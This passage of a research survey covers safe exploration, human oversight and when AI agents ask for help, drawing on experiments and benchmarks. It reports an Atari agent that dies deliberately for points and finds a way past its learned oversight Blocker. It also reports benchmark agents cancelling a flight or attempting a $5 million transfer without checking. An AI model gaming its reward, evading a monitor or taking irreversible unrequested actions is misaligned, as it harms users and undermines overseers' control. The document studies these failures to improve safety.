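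That model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every option an estimate and a standard deviation. SafeOpt turns these into lower and upper confidence bounds and uses the lower bound to certify new options as safe. It then measures the most uncertain of the certified options that might be the best or might certify a new option if the result is good enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option it tries is safe, and after a finite number of measurements it finds one within ε of the best it can reach. Noise makes the reachable region slightly smaller. In the example, an agent that can learn values only to within 0.02 stops short of 0.58.

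Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In a test on film ratings, a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, but an ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation was unsafe. SafeOpt also rarely chose an unsafe setting in data on the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries.

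### Being able to get back

SafeOpt can switch directly to any certified option, but a robot has to travel between states, and a safe state may have no safe way out. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that meet the safety constraint now from those where the agent will also keep meeting it if it follows its policy.

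Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to an agent that moves between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a new state to the region it may visit only under three conditions:

- Measurements at states it has already cleared certify the new state as safe.
- The agent can get there in one step from a cleared state.
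- A path through certified states leads back.

The agent must know in advance where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe. Under this assumption and those of SafeOpt, it explores the whole region it can safely reach, up to the accuracy of its measurements, and with high probability never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the simulation set the limit at 25. The area contains a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition never tried to climb a steep slope, but it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed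 the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The experiment is good evidence that the return condition matters, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee. For 100 measurements and δ = 5%, the theorem requires confidence bounds more than 360 standard deviations from the mean on each side, even if the term for the complexity of *f* is only 1. The experiment used 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls below that lower bound about 8% of the time. The researchers also had to tune the model to this terrain to make exploration both safe and useful.

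Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the return condition to systems with continuous states. The learner in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) handles random dynamics and selects only trajectories it can certify as both safe and very likely to end in a reset.

### Limits on the expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a reward and a cost, such as the fuel a vehicle burns or the wear on a machine. The agent has to keep its expected total cost per episode below a limit, although at first it doesn't know the costs or where its actions lead. It observes the cost of every step it takes, and in most of this work the environment resets after each episode.

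To respect the limit from the first episode, the agent needs a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin *d*. It can then explore by running a new policy in a small share of episodes and the safe one in the rest. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs at most 0.8, and an episode has ten steps that cost at most 1 each. With no data, the agent must assume that a new policy costs 10 per episode. It can run that policy with a probability of about 2.2%, because 0.022 × 10 + 0.978 × 0.8 is about 1. Once it has enough data to bound the new policy's cost at 1.8, it can run that policy 20% of the time. If the safe policy cost 0.98, leaving a margin of only 0.02, the agent could explore in only one episode in 451 at the start.

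A small margin therefore makes learning slow. Under earlier methods, regret over *T* episodes grew at least as fast as √*T*/*d*. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, first use the known policy to search for one with a larger margin, then explore from it. If ρ is the largest margin of any policy, their method's regret is on the order of √*T*/ρ + 1/(*d*ρ), omitting logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. With a million episodes, *d* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this expression equals 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √*T*/*d*. They also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on *T*, *d* and ρ, except by logarithmic factors.

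Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when the agent knows less. Their results hold with high probability:

| What the agent knows at the start | Violations of the limit while it learns |
|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its expected costs | None |
| A strictly safe policy, but not its costs | None |
| Only that a strictly safe policy exists | A total that stays constant however many episodes follow |

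If only the final policy has to be safe, the agent doesn't need a safe policy to start from. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to learn the final policy. The bound is larger by a factor of *H*²/ζ² if that policy may not exceed the safety limit at all than if it may exceed it slightly. Here *H* is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. With ten steps and ζ = 0.5, the factor is 400.

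These limits give weak protection against an irreversible mistake because they apply to an average. In Zuo and Stradi's method, the first new policy picks its actions at random. In the example, it could incur a cost of 10 in a single episode, ten times the limit, and the agent would still comply because it runs such a policy in only one episode in 46. That is acceptable when the cost is fuel, but not when it is a fatal crash. Liaw and Plaut note that the guarantees of zero violation rely on a known margin and a bound on how bad any single violation can be.

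*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a stricter measure: staying under the limit at one step cannot offset exceeding it at another. However, its agent does not know a safe policy at the start, so it may exceed the limits while exploring.

### Handing over in the middle of an episode

An agent can also decide at each step whether to continue with its new policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the action and then follow the safe policy from there. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has used 4. It may take an action with an estimate of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7. (These figures leave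 out discounting.)

The agent trains its new policy in a learned simulation where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, so the new policy learns to avoid such situations if a better safe route exists. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and collected more reward than other methods on standard benchmarks, and also worked on a real robot.

The safety theorem again limits the expected cost, and it requires a lot of prior knowledge. The safe policy must meet the limit in every environment the agent initially considers possible, and these must include the true one. Designers can obtain such a policy from recorded data or a simulator, but they need a trustworthy bound on how much the simulator differs from reality.

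Vignola and colleagues replace the pessimistic estimate with random samples. Their agent draws many possible models of the environment and runs a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in all of them. This is safe if at least one sample is close to the true environment, but guaranteeing that can take a very large number of samples. For example, if a state consists of four numbers, the bound on the prior model's error is 2, and a randomly drawn error function stays within the tolerance 5% of the time, their formula requires about 1.4 billion samples for 95% confidence. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

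### Learning only where an error is affordable

Liaw and Plaut's agent always has a safe choice, because it can abstain for a reward of zero. It needs neither a known margin nor a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be. Otherwise, it follows a task policy that works on familiar inputs and observes a noisy reward that averages at most 1. This is a contextual bandit problem, meaning that the agent sees an input before it picks an action.

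Each input is a list of *n* numbers, and its distance from the origin represents how unfamiliar it is. Committing has a positive reward at the origin. This reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so it can fall only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

Two impossibility results show how cautious the agent must be. Suppose inputs far from the origin are so common that the average distance from it is infinite, and the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms behave this way because they begin by trying every action.

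Caution cannot help if every input is far from the familiar ones. Suppose a run has *T* = 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar ones, and *L* = 1. Committing either always earns 1 or always loses 999, with equal probability. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the good case, an average loss of 500. An agent that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case, an average loss of at least 499.5. The agent can't find out which case applies without committing, so its regret grows in proportion to *T* whatever it does.

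Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only where an error is affordable. It works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the origin, and divide it into small cubes with sides of length *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)).
2. If an input lies outside the region, abstain.
3. If it lies inside, commit, unless earlier rewards in the same cube already show that committing there is harmful.

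With a million rounds, one number per input and *L* = 1, the region runs from −13.8 to 13.8 and contains about 2,760 cubes of length 0.01. A single commitment there loses less than 14, which is little compared with a million rounds, but the agent may repeat a losing commitment many times. If committing in some cube loses 1 on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent may commit there about 460 times before it is sure enough to stop.

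For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, the expected regret is sublinear. Omitting constants, it is at most

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · P(‖*x*‖ ≥ ln *T*).

The first term covers learning inside the region. It falls below *T*, the most an agent could lose by always abstaining, after about 24 million rounds for *n* = 1 and about 10³⁹⁰ rounds for *n* = 10. The second term is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside the region. With a Gaussian distribution of variance 5, almost no inputs fall outside the region in a run of a million rounds. With a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, about 4.6% do, and the share is still 2.3% in a run of 10¹² rounds.

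Liaw and Plaut simulated both distributions in runs of up to 500,000 rounds. When committing earned 1 − |*x*|, a standard optimistic algorithm did well on the Gaussian inputs, where extreme values are rare, but very badly on the Cauchy inputs. The cautious algorithm did well on both. When committing always earned 1, both algorithms did well. The simulations matched the theory's assumptions exactly, so they do not show how the cautious algorithm would perform if inputs drifted over time or rewards changed abruptly. The cautious algorithm must also be given the amount of noise, the length of the run and *L*.

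This agent becomes less cautious in a longer run, because the trusted region grows with *T*. Plaut and colleagues' agent with a mentor becomes more cautious. In their model, one catastrophe makes success impossible, whereas here it is a finite loss that a long enough run can offset. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying traps that the agent can never escape.

### What the missing answers cost

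Suppose an agent has no mentor, and the vessel that cracks above an unknown temperature does so above 0.6. If stress in the vessel's wall rises gradually and a gauge measures it, an agent using SafeOpt can approach 0.6 safely. If nothing measurable changes before the vessel cracks, no value of *L* is valid, as with local generalization, and Liaw and Plaut's assumption fails for the same reason. The agent must then stay at the temperatures it knew to be safe at the start and forgo any reward from hotter ones. An agent with a limit on its expected cost could still explore, but it would crack some vessels and have to replace them.

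A learner could locate the vessel's cracking temperature to within 0.1% of the range, without heating it, by asking ten well-chosen questions of an engineer who knows the vessel. For the machine that resonates at 0.7, asking the engineer about a speed of 0.9 would reveal the second safe range, which safe measurements cannot find. But if the vessel is a new type and nobody knows where it cracks, the engineer could only guess, and a gauge would be more useful.

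## What asking has cost in experiments

Asking an engineer ten questions is a small burden if the engineer is on hand and answers correctly. In experiments, the burden has also included hours of watching and the damage done by wrong answers. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured this burden for an agent that learned Atari video games while a person blocked its catastrophic actions.

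### A person who watches every frame

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one forbidden outcome for each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Training had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
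2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold so that it would rather block a safe action than miss a catastrophic one.
3. The Blocker replaced the overseer, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still left about 100 deaths in a million frames.

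Agents that received a large penalty but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently.

In the game Road Runner, a model trained to stand in for a supervisor, called the Blocker, failed to keep an agent from dying. The agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level, where it earns points more easily. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to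 the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker let through about one-twentieth as many deaths, so the supervisor's labeling mistakes had probably caused many of the earlier deaths.

The hours of labour equal the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone attempts to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, so a safer agent can take longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and deadly ledges, Saunders and colleagues projected at least a year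 of labour.

The person spends nearly all of that time on frames in which nothing is wrong. The researchers suggest calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but then the rule for calling must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), later systems for training physical robots have generally left the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to do all three and keeps a person as a backstop.

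### Robots that ask which option is right

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, let the robot decide when it needs a person. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the method adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
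2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using 400 labelled scenarios. For a target of 85%, the right option has to pass the threshold in about 89% of these scenarios, to allow for the sample being unrepresentative. With 99% confidence, the right option then passes in at least 85% of new scenarios from the same source. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks more often. In the kitchen scenarios, it asked 67% of the time with the language model PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, for the same share of correct plans.

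A plan with several steps needs a stricter threshold, since five steps that are each correct 95% of the time are all correct only 77% of the time. For such plans, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability that the correct option receives at any step.

The table shows results with real robot arms. The uncalibrated rule adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until they reach a set total. The researchers chose that total so that both rules would produce correct plans equally often.

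| Task | Rule for asking | Requests for help | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food to a person's taste | Never | 0 | 62% |
| Sorting food to a person's taste | Uncalibrated | 72% of steps | 28% |
| Sorting food to a person's taste | KnowNo, 75% target | 58% of steps | 26% |
| Kitchen errands | Never | 0 | 49% |
| Kitchen errands | Uncalibrated | 81% of tasks | 25% |
| Kitchen errands | KnowNo, 85% target | 67% of tasks | 24% |

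Asking cut failures by half or more, but the food-sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its runs, so a person had to stay nearby. The researchers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee does not cover such failures, and it assumes that the robot has a correct description of the scene and that the person answers faithfully.

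Labelling the 400 scenarios took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for the longer ones, about as long as the oversight in Atari. A home with different objects and habits could need a new set of labelled scenarios.

### When to hand control to an expert

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study an agent that trains without an expert and has access to one only when it faces unfamiliar tasks. At every step, either the agent or the expert acts. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. All the experts are programs.

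For each step the expert takes, the agent loses a share α of the expert's average reward per step. If α is 0.5, an agent that hands over 40% of its steps loses a fifth of that average reward. The researchers vary α between 0 and 1 and combine the results into one score, so a method does well only if its requests add enough reward to justify the penalty.

The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help. Some ask when the agent's action probabilities show low confidence, and others when a detector classifies the input as unfamiliar. The simplest asks at random, at a preset rate. To choose such rates and thresholds without the expert, the researchers had a deliberately undertrained agent ask the fully trained one for help on the training tasks.

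No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated rules in several. The confidence rules did significantly better than the detector in ten environments. So a more elaborate method did not generally beat simple uncertainty rules, which did not reliably beat random asking.

Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a rule for when to ask, with access to the expert and the test tasks, and it did substantially better in ten environments. Such rules usually worked best when they had direct access to the environment instead of relying only on the agent's internal signals. An agent trained only to work alone apparently learns little about when it will fail.

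These results are discouraging for the mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, which needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations. But they don't test the algorithm directly, because the benchmark's detector measures how far a situation departs from the agent's own training, while the algorithm compares the situation with the mentor's past answers.

### How often language-model agents ask

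Language-model agents can ask questions in plain language, but they often fail to notice when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated human questions, and it passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

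| Model and task | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
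| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The pass rates are so low partly because missing one fact is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of obtaining each of four facts obtains all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases. Many gaps only show up during the work, so asking everything at the start would not solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not inspect the databases, it obtained only 11% of the missing facts.

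Newer models still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personalities give tasks to agents that operate a computer. On tasks that call for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. *iPrefBench* (2026) finds that agents on mobile phones word their questions well but often fail to recognise when they need to ask.

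Success rates can hide an agent's failure to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 112 runs by four models on tasks whose wording didn't specify which item the user meant. The agents ended with the right item in 78 runs, but in 69 of those, at least two items still fitted what the agent knew when it chose. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. A reliable learner would have abstained in those 69 runs, but a test that checks only the outcome counts them as successes.

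### Acting first and noticing later

A question can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of 100 sessions with incomplete office tasks, but its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

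*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about a nearly identical one, for instance because two sources conflict. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair entirely right, and one that decides by coin toss gets at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those where they should have refused or asked.

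In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output.

The models declined about as often in tasks where their actions would change something (63%) as in tasks that only required a report (62%). In theory, though, an agent should be far more willing to ask before an irreversible step than before one it can undo.

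Training can improve a model's decisions about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, asking a question increases the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had uncovered. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned a general ability to recognise missing information.

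*When and What to Ask* (2026) detects needless questions by measuring how often a model answers clear instructions directly, separately from how often it questions vague ones. On the same instructions, the trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) questioned 86% of the vague ones and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

### A cap on missed help

A designer may want to limit how often an agent fails to get help it needed. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call this missed support, which they define as the agent acting alone when help would have improved its output. They first let three older models decide when to ask for help, which meant further findings about the patient in diagnosis and hints from a stronger model in mathematics.

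| Model and task | Errors alone | Errors with help every time | Cases in which it asked | Useful help it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 50% | 24% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 43% | 33% | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 56% | 45% | 54% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 9% | 8% | 65% | 86% |

The models in the top two rows chose when to ask hardly better than chance, since an agent that asked at random would have the same figure in the last two columns. The model in the bottom row asked in 65% of cases, although help would have corrected its answer in only 4%.

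Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm makes the decision instead. For a chosen limit α, it works as follows:

1. Compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely help is to improve the output.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, ask. If not, ask anyway with a small probability μ.
3. If the agent asked and the help was useful, adjust the threshold. Lower it if the score was below it, and otherwise raise it slightly.

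Without the random requests, the agent would never discover what it was missing. Suppose α is 20%, μ is 10% and the step size is 0.01. A useful request then lowers the threshold by 0.07 if the case falls below it, and raises the threshold by 0.002 if the case falls above it. These changes cancel out on average when two-ninths of the cases where help is useful fall below the threshold. The agent asks in a tenth of those, so it misses nine-tenths of two-ninths of the useful cases, which is 20%, the value of α.

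The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs and requires no calibration set, but the missed share may exceed α by a margin. In this example, at 95% confidence, the margin is 77 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would have been useful and 6 points after 100,000. Results in practice were better than this margin suggests, with the missed share converging towards its target in all 12 combinations of model and task. At the same missed share, using scores learned from earlier outcomes led to fewer requests than letting the models decide when to ask in nearly every combination. Using the models' stated confidence gave inconsistent results and sometimes led to more requests than letting them decide.

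The algorithm needs feedback after each request on whether the help was useful. In the diagnosis and mathematics experiments, this feedback came from the data sets' correct answers, which a deployed agent would not have. The cap also doesn't account for help that makes answers worse. For Qwen 2.5 7B, further findings corrected 10.6% of diagnoses, but overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so they must have turned about 11% of diagnoses from right to wrong.

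### Asking before and learning after

An agent that relies on remembered answers may keep using them after they go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored its user's preference for Coke. If the user switches to Sprite, the agent keeps bringing Coke without asking, because it already has a preference in memory. So besides asking when it finds no relevant preference, the paper's agent updates its memory when the user corrects it after it acts.

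The experiments used simulated users, 40 for a household robot and 20 for online shopping, whose preferences changed halfway through. The table gives error rates in tests where the agents received no feedback and had to rely on what they had stored.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68% | 55% | 72% | 73% |
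| Only asks beforehand | 46% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Only learns from corrections | 32% | 32% | 61% | 33% |
| Does both | 30% | 31% | 59% | 30% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions before acting did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It had stopped asking because its notes left it with no uncertainty. Corrections alone brought most of the benefit, but each one comes after a mistake, which is acceptable if the agent serves the wrong drink but too late if it cracks a vessel.

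Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, the agent asks two questions about each, every question has four equally likely answers, and preferences change three times. Ignoring constants, the bound is 200/4² + 3, or about 16 mistakes. The measured error rates are far higher. The bound assumes that the agent needs only one correction after each change, but the simulated users' tastes also depended on circumstances such as tiredness or cold weather.

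### Supervisors in theory and in practice

Most of these supervisors were programs, which reply immediately and don't get tired. The simulated human of Trinh and colleagues is a language model that returns a stored answer to a relevant question and labels any other question irrelevant. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* were less dependable, and 9% of their answers conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. Under the rule of Hossain and colleagues, if 9% of replies are wrong, an agent should ask only when its own chance of error exceeds 9% plus the penalty for asking. Comparisons within the same task did not show clearly whether asking helped, since cases with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five.

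Human supervisors also take time to respond. The overseer in Pong needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres in that time. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, and they chose catastrophes that an overseer could still prevent at the last moment. Fading attention may explain some of the wrong labels in Road Runner, but the researchers did not measure it.

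The experiments raised problems for several assumptions of the theory of learning from a mentor. The theory assumes that the mentor's answers are correct, and wrong labels greatly weakened the Blocker. It also assumes that the answers carry over to similar inputs, and the Blocker failed on a position unlike its examples. Finally, it assumes that the mentor's policy does not change, and the household agent that only asked beforehand did badly after its users' preferences changed.

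Two central claims remain largely untested. One is that queries become rare over a single long run, but most tests of language-model agents consist of separate tasks. The other concerns irreversible mistakes, and no mistake in these experiments was truly irreversible, because games restart and simulated bank accounts hold no money. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence of long-term safety. A million independent steps without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about three in a million per step. An agent with a risk that high would have about a 5% chance of completing the next million steps without a catastrophe.
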